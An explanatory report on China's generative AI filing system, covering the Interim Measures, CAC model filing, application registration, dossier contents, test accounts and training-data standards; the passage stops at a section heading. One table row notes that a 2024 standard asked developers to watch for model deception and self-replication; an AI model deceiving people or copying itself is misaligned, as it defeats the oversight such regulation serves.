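# China's generative AI filing system and what it tells the state about large-scale model training

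## Which models China requires developers to file

Generative AI services produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to put it through a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The requirement comes from a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), and from the practice CAC officials have developed around it.

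Officials built the filing system to control content, but developers who file also tell the state a good deal about themselves and their models. A government that wanted to limit or supervise large training runs would first need to know who is running them, and the filings are one source China's government might use. What it would learn from them depends on which models developers have to file and when.

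The CAC, which receives the filings, is mainly a content regulator that censors the Chinese internet. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it up in 2011. The agency is directly under the Central Committee of the Communist Party and acts as the executive arm of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Each province has its own internet office, which a developer normally deals with first.

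### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. In pre-training, the developer starts with random numbers and runs an enormous body of text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, a general-purpose model that the developer or anyone else with the weights can build on. Pre-training a large model uses thousands of chips in a single run that can last months.

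Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on a much smaller, hand-picked set of examples, such as good answers to customer questions or requests the model should refuse. This changes the model's weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights), so a company can fine-tune a capable model without pre-training one. Many companies leave the weights unchanged and instead write standing instructions for the model, or connect it to a store of documents from which it looks up passages before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Chinese filing practice depends heavily on whether a company has changed the weights.

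Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. This would occupy 2,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for about three months. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 150,000 times less, and 32 of the chips could finish in about an hour. The three-month run matters far more than the one-hour run to anyone who wants to supervise large training runs, but the Interim Measures contain no compute threshold that would distinguish them.

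Chinese institutions do distinguish elsewhere between pre-training a base model, fine-tuning and building an application. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering large-model projects on campus, has a separate box for each.

### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The legal trigger for filing dates from November 2018, when the CAC introduced security assessments for online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", as translated in Creemers's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Article 2 of the rules defines these as forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, streaming, mini-apps and similar services, and any other service that gives people a channel for public opinion or could incite them to particular actions. The provider does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The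 assessment covers matters such as real-name checks, user logs and technical help for the police. The provider must submit its report to the local internet and police authorities before the service goes online.

The CAC and three other agencies then applied the public-opinion condition to algorithms, in provisions that took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions were aimed mainly at recommendation feeds, but Article 2, in Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), already lists generative and synthetic algorithms alongside those that rank, filter and recommend. Article 24 created the algorithm filing, which providers that meet the condition must submit online within ten working days of starting their service. They give their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text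 they intend to publish. If the papers are complete, the authorities must grant the filing within 30 working days. As worded, the algorithm filing is a notification, because the service may already have users and officials check whether the papers are complete. Article 27 also requires a security assessment for providers that meet the public-opinion condition.

The deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is a Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, so it largely overlaps with generative AI. Article 19, in the translation on the legal database CYRILLA, requires service providers that meet the public-opinion condition to make the algorithm filing, along with the firms that give them technical support. One model can therefore have two filings. According to Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter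 ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as technical support, for the products it sells to business clients.

App stores were acting on the deep synthesis provisions before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app-store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, quotes the operator's explanation to developers, which cited those provisions and missing licences.

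The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final text in July. Han Kun lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) noted in *平衡与发展* that the drafters took up public comments and changed the final text to expressly exclude research, development and use that do not serve the mainland public. They expected this to greatly lighten the burden on developers at the research stage. So the drafters deliberately left laboratory training out of the Interim Measures.

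### What Articles 2 and 17 require

Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) requires anyone who provides a generative AI service that meets the public-opinion condition to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state rules. The provider must also file its algorithm, and any later changes or cancellation, under the 2022 provisions. Article 17 creates no new procedure and does not mention large models or any measure of their size.

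The duty to file applies to generative AI services and falls on their providers. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide such a service, including through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another company's model. A laboratory that trains a model but does not offer it to anyone outside is not a provider, so it has no duty to file.

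Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for the public within mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without providing a service to that public. The exemption has no size limit, so even a training run on ten thousand chips is exempt until it leads to a public service on the mainland. The Measures also cover services provided from outside the mainland, which the CAC can have blocked under Article 20 if they reach mainland users in breach of the rules.

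Once a developer opens a public service, the Interim Measures also apply to how it trained its model. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources in pre-training and later training. Under Article 19, officials can require a provider to explain the source and amount of its training data. A developer has no obligations to the CAC under these articles until it becomes a provider. From then on, officials can require these explanations even if it pre-trained the model privately a year earlier.

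The public-opinion condition seems to exclude very few products. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time is hardly a forum or a public account, so to meet the 2018 definition it would have to count as a service that can incite the public to act. That question rarely seems to matter in practice, because Bit Wise found that the fuller procedure for generative AI generally covers all public-facing products, including ordinary chatbots and image generators.

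Legal advisers disagree about which procedures the condition governs. Mondaq's guide for companies, *企业AI备案了吗？*, makes it the last of four questions and applies it only to the security assessment and the algorithm filing. On that reading, any service offered to the public would have to complete the other procedures. The CAC addresses all of its procedures to services that meet the condition. The regulator's own wording should carry more weight, but the choice of reading would probably change the requirements for few public chatbots.

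### Three procedures where the law has one

Read literally, Article 17 would have required the same light notification for chatbots as for recommendation feeds, but CAC officials wanted more. In the summer of 2023, lawyers called the stricter review "security assessment 2.0" because the authorities had fallen back on a 2018 assessment for new technologies. It later became known as large-model filing (大模型备案), or model filing. Bit Wise describes the result as a dual system. A company usually completes the algorithm filing first, which is fairly easy and largely a formality. Public-facing generative products then need a model filing, in which officials test the model directly, often more than once.

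No article of the Interim Measures describes the model filing. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. In 2024 the lawyers disagreed about who starts the process. Some said that the company applies, and others said that the CAC asks for a model filing after the company submits its algorithm filing.

Local governments have since put the steps in writing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, calls the model filing 上线备案 ("filing for going online"). The developer gets the form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model, and submits the papers with test accounts. The provincial office then reviews the papers and tests the model. A developer that fails at this stage corrects its papers or adjusts its model and resubmits. If the developer passes,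 the office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews everything again and issues a filing number. The model filing also requires much more paperwork than an algorithm filing, which takes four documents.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan described regulators withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou procedure is much closer to Sheehan's account, since a developer whose model fails the tests gets no filing number. But it is an unusual licence because, as a lawyer told Bit Wise, nobody can really fail for good. Developers adjust the model and try again, and some may repeat this for a long time.

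Companies that build on another company's filed model can use a shorter procedure called application registration (登记). A notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026), assigns this procedure to local internet offices. Registration covers applications and functions that directly call the capabilities of a filed model through an API or by other means. In Guangzhou, applicants do not have to submit a security assessment report. The underlying model has already been through the full procedure, so the local office mostly needs to learn who runs the new product and which model it calls. By the end of October 2026, 955 products had been registered, compared with 1,245 services with a model filing. Bit Wise's lawyers had reported in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering reserving the full procedure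 for riskier models. Registration reduces that workload, whether or not it resulted from those discussions.

The algorithm filing's relationship to the other two is less clear. In *China Trends and Developments*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, say that a product's search or ranking algorithm needs the algorithm filing and its generative part needs the model filing. This division fits the legal text badly, because Article 17 applies the algorithm filing to generative services themselves. Sabio, writing for a firm that sells help with filings, says in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a public generative service may need both. A cautious developer would therefore plan for both filings.

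### Five common cases

The table shows how these rules apply to five kinds of product, on the assumption that a service open to the public also meets the public-opinion condition. On the cautious reading, each service in the table that needs a model filing or a registration also needs an algorithm filing.

| Product | Model filing | Application registration | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own chatbot, open to the mainland public | Yes | No | The lab provides the service and controls the model |
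| An open model that a company fine-tunes, runs itself and offers to the public | Yes | No | The company controls its own version of the weights |
| A public app that calls a filed model | No | Yes | The weights stay as filed and the app calls them directly |
| A tool used only inside a company | No | No | Article 2 exempts it, because the public gets no service |
| A service sold to business clients | Disputed; yes if clients count as "the public" and the seller runs its own model | Disputed; yes if clients count as "the public" and the service calls a filed model | How open the client base is, and whether clients pass the service on to outsiders |

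The boundary between filing and registration is unclear for fine-tuned models. According to Sabio, a company that changes a model's weights needs the full model filing, while one that only writes prompts can probably register. Mondaq's guide says that a company that hosts an unfiled open model under its own name normally needs a model filing, even if it hasn't fine-tuned the model. For a model that is already filed, the public rules don't specify how much fine-tuning makes a new filing necessary, which leaves local offices a lot of discretion. The guide suggests considering whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially, and who controls the model and answers for its output.

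The filings are therefore a poor register of large training runs. A company that fine-tunes a model for an hour goes through the same procedure as a laboratory that pre-trains one for three months, and both receive a filing number. A model filing establishes that a company controls a model and wants to offer it to the public, but not that the company pre-trained it.

Foreign firms have used both routes. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for multinationals, gives the example of Mercedes-Benz, whose in-car assistant calls a ByteDance model that already had a filing. Siemens completed an independent filing for its own model, 小禹, in December 2025. In both cases the applicant was a legal entity inside China. An app that calls an unfiled foreign model generally cannot use registration, which requires a filed model.

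Companies that call a filed model sometimes assume that they have no obligations of their own. Mondaq's guide describes one that had built a question-and-answer function on a filed model and believed it had nothing more to do. The local internet office disagreed during an inspection and made the company correct this. In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month national campaign against abuses in AI applications, and failure to file or register was the first of seven problems listed for the opening phase, as reported in HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in that phase, but that figure covers all seven problems, not just failure to file or register.

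The exemption for internal tools is the most settled of the five cases, but it covers only the internal use, not everything a company does with the tool. If the same assistant answers staff on the intranet and customers on the website, the company has to assess the two uses separately, and the customer-facing one needs a filing or a registration. Software that has been on the market for years can also come under the rules when its maker adds a chat or summary function. Laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply to internal tools.

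The Interim Measures don't define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover services sold to businesses. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes two readings. On the narrow reading, a seller is outside the rules if it serves a fixed set of named clients with tightly controlled access, and those clients use the AI only internally. On the broad reading, companies can also be members of the public. The rules would then cover a seller that offers a standard AI service to any business that wants it, and might cover one whose clients build the service into products for their own customers.

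Lawyers' reports suggest that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that the authorities' relatively broad reading may cover some products meant only for enterprise users. These are anecdotes from 2024 about a procedure that varied from company to company. Article 22 also supports the broad reading, because its definition of a provider expressly includes services delivered through an API, and API customers are very often businesses. A model developer that lets anyone sign up for its API would be unwise to rely on the exemption, while one that builds a closed system for a single bank has a much better argument for it.

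### When the duty arises

Whenever developers must file, the duty arises late in development. The timeline below follows a laboratory that pre-trains its own model and then releases a chatbot.

| Point in time | What the laboratory does | What it owes the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Many months before launch | Collects data, secures chips, pre-trains the base model | No filing |
| After pre-training | Fine-tunes the model and tests it internally | No filing |
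| With a launch in view | Gets the form, writes its assessment, sets up test accounts | The dossier for the model filing |
| During the review, often several months | Answers questions, may fine-tune again | A model that passes the provincial and national reviews |
| After the filing number arrives | Can open the service to the public | The model name and filing number, on display in the product |
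| Up to ten working days after launch | Runs the service | The algorithm filing, if it has not completed this earlier |
| Later | Updates or withdraws the service | Changes to the filed details, or cancellation |

The ten-day deadline in the table comes from the 2022 algorithm provisions and, on its own, would let a company launch before filing. In practice, companies must go through the model filing before launch. The closest written basis for this is the security-assessment part of Article 17, since the 2018 rules already required a report before a covered service went online.

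Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions on Apple's devices, completed its filing with the CAC on 8 July 2026, before its launch in China. The analyst Liu Dingding explained in Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* that a completed filing does not mean an immediate launch, and that Apple's timetable remained unknown.

Training sometimes continues after a developer files. Bit Wise's lawyers described reviews in which developers went through several more rounds of fine-tuning until the CAC was satisfied with the model's behavior. Officials therefore have some influence on training while it is under way. But this fine-tuning takes relatively little compute and only hours or days. By then the pre-training run is over, and the chips may well be in use for the next model.

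Filing comes late because the duty applies to public services, so it cannot arise much before there is a service to offer. Peking University's form for its own projects does cover earlier stages, with boxes for work still in development or testing and a line for the expected release date. A commercial laboratory two weeks into a three-month pre-training run has no equivalent form to send to the CAC.

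## What a developer submits with a filing

A developer that applies for a model filing hands over a dossier of forms, documents and test accounts. The Guangzhou guide lists the contents in three groups:

- **Information:** basic details, the product's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data, content moderation, download links, test accounts, and descriptions of the company and product.
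- **Documents:** the filing form, a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotating data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
- **Access:** details of the API, test accounts with the added moderation layer, and test accounts without it.

Each group ends in "etc.", so a local office may ask for more. The same list, except for the security assessment report, applies to application registration.

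The list doesn't seem specific to Guangzhou. In 2024 Bit Wise listed five attachments to a model filing, all of which are among the Guangzhou documents. An appendix to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), a comparison of Chinese and British registers, also lists the service agreement, annotation rules and keyword list as additional documents for a model filing.

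### The paperwork

According to the 2026 comparison, a developer submits its business licence, its legal representative's identity document, a signed compliance letter and its website registration or licence. It also names a person responsible for the algorithm and submits that person's identity document and proof of employment, so officials have a named employee to contact at every company that files. These details help the state learn who develops large models, although a company may have built its product on a base model that someone else trained.

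An official will probably learn more about the model from the security assessment report than from any other document. The developer writes it about its own product, or pays someone else to. The 2026 comparison describes it as an extended version of the self-assessment in the algorithm filing, with added material on the security of the data and the model. The likely template is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a national standard that the state market regulator (SAMR) issued with the national standards body and that took effect on 1 November 2025. It has chapters on training data, the model and safety measures, and a long appendix on assessment methods. A report that followed it would at least touch on what went into the model. But in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an English version from a Georgetown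 University research centre, the translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

The data-annotation rules are instructions for the people who label training examples, write sample answers or grade the model's answers. They come close to a statement of how the developer wants its model to behave. They are also a sign that the developer did some fine-tuning, because most hand-labelled examples are used for that. An official would learn very little from them about pre-training, which uses mostly unlabelled text.

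The keyword list describes the filter around the model, so a developer could replace the model and keep the same list. The list shows officials which subjects the developer blocks and whether it has kept up with what the censors want, but not what information the model contains or how the developer trained it.

The test questions are more useful, because officials can check them. If a developer reports that its model handled a set of questions well, a tester can ask the model the same questions through a test account and compare the answers. The choice of questions also shows which risks the developer looked for. An official could not learn from a set of only political questions whether the model can, for example, write malicious software.

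Developers write the last two documents for their users. The service agreement identifies the company that provides the service and sets out the terms of use, and it probably contains little about the model. The privacy policy can matter more, because it may show whether the company trains on its users' conversations. Alibaba's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, a public notice about the filings behind its Qwen app, states that the company may use users' prompts and the model's replies for further training, after encrypting the text and removing identifying details, and that users who object can contact the company. An official who read a similar clause in a privacy policy would know that the training data can keep growing after the filing, with conversations that didn't exist when the developer pre-trained the model.

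Preparing all this takes enough work that local governments pay for help. In a 2025 tender, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*, the Xuhui district of Shanghai budgeted 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to coach local companies. The contractor must hold at least 40 advisory sessions on model filings and 20 on registrations by the end of August 2026, and help companies correct security weaknesses before they apply. Coaching probably makes the dossiers more complete, but it also means that officials read some answers that consultants know will pass, which may reveal less about how a particular developer works.

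### The two kinds of test account

The API details show how other software can connect to the model. An official can see from them that a developer could supply other companies as well as its own users. A tester could presumably also use the API to send thousands of questions automatically.

The test accounts are the only part of the dossier that gives officials direct experience of the model. Developers create them in two versions because a commercial chatbot is a model with filters around it. Alibaba's notice describes the sequence for Qwen:

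1. The user enters text, code, an image, audio, video or an office document.
2. A safety filter checks the input. If the input fails, the user gets a stock reply and the model generates nothing.
3. If the input passes, the model generates an answer.
4. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

Officials can use an account with the moderation layer to see what the public would see, and one without it to get answers that come much more directly from the model. The company may still have written standing instructions that shape those answers, since the guide mentions only added moderation policies.

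Suppose a tester puts the same 100 sensitive questions to both accounts. All 100 replies from the moderated account are acceptable, but 30 from the unmoderated account are not. The tester now knows that fine-tuning dealt with 70 of the questions and that the product depends on its filters for the other 30. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can get the 30 unacceptable answers, because the filters aren't part of the weights. With only the moderated account, the tester could not have known whether the model needed the filters.

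Even the unmoderated account reveals little about how a developer trained its model, because the model's answers don't show how many chips the developer used or for how long. The Guangzhou list does not include the model's weights, source code or training logs. The "download links" in the first group are most likely links to the app.

### What is on the form

The CAC's own form, the 生成式人工智能(大语言模型)上线备案申请表, would show what officials want to know about the model itself, but Chinese-language web searches turned up no copy, so its exact fields are unconfirmed. The first group in the Guangzhou list is probably a fair guide to the form's headings. That group includes training data and the workings of the algorithm, but not chips or computing power.

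Peking University's form for its own campus projects is much more detailed. The table lists the form's main questions about how a project built its model.

| Subject | Fields on the university's form |
|---|---|
| Base model, if the project fine-tuned one | Name and official website; domestic or foreign; commercial arrangement or free open source; whether it has a filing and, if so, the filing company, date and number |
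| Design and software | Transformer (the design behind most language models) or another; training framework, meaning the software library used for training |
| Training chips | Number and manufacturer |
| Outside cloud or servers | Name of the supplier; whether it is foreign, private, state-owned or a public institution; province, or country if abroad |
| Training data overall | Open-source, self-collected or commercial; tokens of Chinese text, English text and code; number of images; hours of video and audio; storage size |
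| Self-collected data | How the project collected it, and the same amounts |
| Foreign open-source data | A full list of sources, such as Common Crawl or Wikipedia, and the same amounts |

An official with these answers from every developer could see from the chip fields which laboratories train on foreign chips and which on Chinese ones, and from the server fields which train abroad. The token counts would separate a project that trained on trillions of tokens from one that fine-tuned on a few million. The form has no field for the number of parameters or the length of training, so it would not give the training compute directly.

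But this is a university's form, and without a copy of the CAC's form, it is unclear whether the two match. University staff included the base model's filing number, which suggests that they had the national system in mind, and they may have borrowed other fields from it. However, a university has its own reasons to ask about chips and servers, since many projects run on its equipment and it has to answer for what staff and students put online. The form also covers projects that only their own developers use, which do not have to be filed with the CAC. It shows that a Chinese institution can collect information about chips, servers and tokens on a short form, but whether the CAC collects it from companies is unknown.

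### Tracing a product to its base model

The base-model fields would be valuable to officials even without the technical ones, because they link one filing to another. Suppose a Beijing laboratory pre-trains and files model A, a Shenzhen company fine-tunes A and files the result as model B, and a Chengdu start-up registers an app that calls B. The start-up's registration links the app to B. If the Shenzhen company also had to give A's name and filing number, an official could trace the app to the Beijing laboratory in two steps.

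Officials could also use the same records in the other direction, to trace a model to the products built on it. If they found a serious fault in A, they could look up every filing and registration that names A, then those that name the models built on A, and so on. This would give them a list of the products that might have inherited the fault and the companies responsible for them. Many small products may descend from a few base models, so this would be much faster than testing every product separately.

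The link from an app to a filed model is well established, because application registration is for products that call a filed model. The link from a fine-tuned model to its base model is less certain, because it depends on whether the CAC's form has a field like the university's or officials get the same information from the assessment report. Officials have a legal reason to want this information, since Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use base models from lawful sources.

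Alibaba's Qwen app shows how the established link works. According to Alibaba's notice, 上海智信普惠科技有限公司 registered the app on 12 May 2025 and received the number Shanghai-TongYi-20250512S0081. Two other companies filed the two models the app uses. Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, filed 通义千问 (Tongyi Qianwen) through its Hangzhou company, and 上海魔搭科技有限公司 filed 通义万相 (Tongyi Wanxiang). The app therefore involves three legal entities, and someone who looked only at the registration would not know which company to ask about training.

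The notice lists each model by family name, without a version or size. A developer can train many models of very different sizes under one name, so an official who has traced an app to "Tongyi Qianwen" still doesn't know which training run produced the weights the app uses. A search for 千问 (Qwen), the name users see, could also miss the app, which is registered under 通义 (Tongyi).

Other gaps would remain even if the CAC's form had all of the university's base-model fields. When a company fine-tunes a foreign open model that has no filing, officials would have only a name and a website, with no dossier from the original developer to consult. A company can also train its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model then gets much of its ability from the older one, although no weights have passed between them. The university's form has no field for this, and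 the company could truthfully leave the base-model section blank.

Tracing also depends on someone combining the records. In the Xuhui tender, model filings must meet the requirements of both the national CAC and the Shanghai office, while registrations follow only Shanghai's. If other provinces divide the work the same way, officials in Beijing would have the dossier for each filed model but might need to ask the provinces for details of the apps that call it.

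### What the algorithm filing adds

Companies submit the older algorithm filing through a national website. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents for it: a signed commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. The company first files information about itself. Once officials approve that information, the company enters details of the algorithm and the product or technical service that uses it.

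The website collects more information than the list of four documents suggests. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied the screenshots in the system's user manual. On one page, a company has to name every open-source and self-built data set it used to train the algorithm and give the source of each. It also has to state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The manual also has headings for the algorithm's strategy and for its risks and safeguards, but no screenshots of those pages.

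The procedure that lawyers call a formality therefore includes fields for training data information that one would expect only in a full model filing. It is easy because officials don't test the product. The manual predates the chatbot rules, and the CAC may have changed the fields since, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* still lists data sources and model architecture among the contents in 2026. The answers may not be very informative for a large language model. A company that names Common Crawl, an enormous public archive of web pages, has correctly identified a data set and its source, but has not disclosed which part of the archive it used or how it cleaned the text.

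Sheehan and Du found that the algorithm filing did not appear to give the government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, contrary to what some commentators had assumed. They also wondered whether officials could make full use of what they received, citing a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to the CAC. That was in 2022, and officials have handled many more filings since.

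### What the public can see

Outsiders see only a small part of either file.

| Procedure | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Company details, data sets and their sources, self-assessment, product information | The filing number and a short description of the algorithm |
| Model filing | The full dossier, with test accounts | An entry in the official lists, with a filing number |
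| Application registration | Much the same dossier, without the security assessment report | An entry in the official lists, with a registration number |

The public description in an algorithm filing covers the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it and what it is for. Early descriptions contained very little information. Among the first 30 filings, which the CAC released in August 2022, the one for the "hot search" ranking on Weibo, a social network, described a sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity multiplied by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du pointed out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

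Alibaba's public text for Qwen is longer but has the same problem. Its main technical content is that the company pre-trained a model on a large amount of text and filters the model's inputs and outputs, which is true of many chatbots. The text doesn't name any data set or give the size of the model or the data.

Outsiders also have trouble matching algorithm filings to models. The CAC publishes model filings separately from the algorithm registry, as Bit Wise noted, and the names in the two need not match. The algorithm behind Qwen is 达摩院交互式多能型合成算法, roughly "DAMO Academy interactive multi-ability synthesis algorithm", which contains neither the app's name nor either model's. A reader can connect them because Alibaba lists them all in one notice. Where a company publishes no such notice, outsiders have to guess which algorithm filing belongs to which model.

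## What the training-data rules make developers disclose

A technical standard, much of it about training data, sets out what a developer should check before writing the security assessment report in its dossier. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the first final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), on 29 February 2024. The current version, SAMR's GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025.

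Neither document is law. TC260-003 had no legal force of its own, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a newsletter article published the day it was released. But the article predicted that companies would follow it closely, because it was the only official text with any detail on the assessment that the Interim Measures require. The "T" in GB/T marks the 2025 version as a recommended standard. Its introduction says that it supports the management of filings, so developers who want a filing number have a strong reason to comply. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other companies that file models helped write it, so large developers probably thought they could meet its demands.

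### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Most of the data rules carried over with small changes. The table lists the differences that affect what officials or the public can learn.

| Subject | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services built on another company's base model | The base model must have a filing | No such rule |
| Assessment report | A result and evidence for every provision; submitted with the filing | No rules on the report |
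| Information that the authorities block | Not allowed as training data | No separate ban |
| Copyright-related training data | Developers should publish a summary | No such recommendation |
| Human check of the training data | At least 4,000 items from the whole collection | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images |
| Long-term risks | Developers should watch for deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons | Not mentioned |

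The 2024 rules on the report are the best public evidence of what officials receive. For each provision, the developer had to write "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". It had to support the first answer with evidence and explain the other two. If the developer did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person who checked the assessment's legality all had to sign the report. A developer could admit that it had missed a requirement, as long as it described what it had done so far and how it planned to comply. Officials would probably learn more from such an admission than from a long list of "conforms" answers.

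The 2025 standard replaces these rules with a long appendix of assessment methods and has no provision on submitting the results. Developers still submit an assessment report, since the Guangzhou guide lists one. Local offices may still expect the 2024 format, because the new standard doesn't mention TC260-003, even to say that it no longer applies.

### The rule on filed base models

TC260-003 required a provider that built its service on a third party's base model to choose one that already had a filing. The newsletter Geopolitechs called this "a big deal", because many Chinese start-ups were then building on Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta. It suggested that the government might want China to have its own models instead of depending on American ones. Companies could still use unfiled models for research and development.

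If officials had fully enforced the rule, it would also have helped them trace where models came from, because they would have had a dossier from the original developer of every base model that other companies used in public services.

The May 2024 draft of the national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), did not include it, and the final 2025 standard did not restore it. The final standard only recommends that providers tell the public which base model they use, and its appendix makes this an optional item in the assessment.

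Part of the rule survives in application registration, which still requires a filed model. But a company that runs a third party's unfiled open model itself can now apply for a model filing, which the 2024 wording would have ruled out. Some local offices may still object to an unfiled foreign base model, but no clause in the current standard forbids using one.

### Checking the data before training

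The standard treats each web domain, each data supplier and each open-source data set as a separate source. A developer then has to do the following:

1. Before collecting from a source, it examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy", it must not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, it samples what it has actually received. If more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy, it must not train on data from that source.
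3. It filters all the data before training, using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories), human reviewers or some combination of them.
4. It tests the result. Human reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must pass.

The 5% limits are requirements in the main text. The sample sizes and pass rates in the fourth step were also requirements in 2024, but the 2025 standard moved them to an appendix of reference methods.

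"Illegal or unhealthy" covers 29 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, including separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The commercial violations include intellectual property infringement, so a website full of pirated novels should fail the 5% test, just as one full of banned political writing would.

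A developer that skipped the filter could not rely on careful choice of sources to pass the final test. If every source were right at the 5% limit, only about 95% of the data would be clean, which is below both pass rates.

Manually checking a random sample of 4,000 documents is enough to estimate the average quality of the data. If 4% of a collection were bad, the sample would usually give a result within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure. But the sample doesn't have to grow with the collection. A developer with a billion documents could pass with 40 million bad ones. If 10,000 of the billion dealt with a rare and dangerous subject, there would be a 96% chance that the sample contained none of them.

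The software check is less convincing, even though it covers far more data. The standard lets developers use keywords and classification models both to filter the data and to test it afterwards. If a developer deletes every text that its classifier flags, then runs the same classifier on a tenth of what remains, the pass rate will be 100%, however many bad texts the classifier missed. So only the human sample in the final test is certain to be independent of the filter.

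### What the developer has to document

The required records depend on how the developer got the data. The 2025 appendix also suggests how many of them an assessor should inspect.

| Kind of data | What the developer needs | What the assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source | Compliance with the licence, or a separate authorisation | At least 10% of the data sets |
| Self-collected, including data the developer produced itself | A record of when and where it got the data; nothing that a website has closed to crawlers | At least 1,000 items for records, then 100 of these for forbidden data |
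| Purchased | A contract; the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, with proof; a record that the developer reviewed them | At least 10% of the transactions |
| Users' input | A record that the users authorised it | At least 10% of the data or 1,000 items |

The developer also needs several sources for each language and each type of data. A developer that uses foreign data, which in this standard includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with mainland data. An assessor checks whether the mix within each batch of training data is reasonable. The standard gives no ratio, so the assessor could accept 20% mainland data from one developer and demand 50% from another without contradicting it.

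The basic standard refers developers to a companion standard for more detail on data. The companion, GB/T 45652-2025, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on the same day. It requires developers to record the web address of every site they collect from and to attach an address or data-set name to each sample. They must also separate and label batches of training data so that someone can later trace what went into the model.

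The companion standard also requires each type of data to come from several sources, each making up at least 1% of that type. Text in different languages counts as different types. Developers probably apply the 1% rule to each *kind* of source, such as websites, other organisations and users, which is how the section on assessment words it. If every domain counted as a separate source, a developer could use at most 100 sources of Chinese text, which would make no sense for a web crawl.

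### An example with three sources

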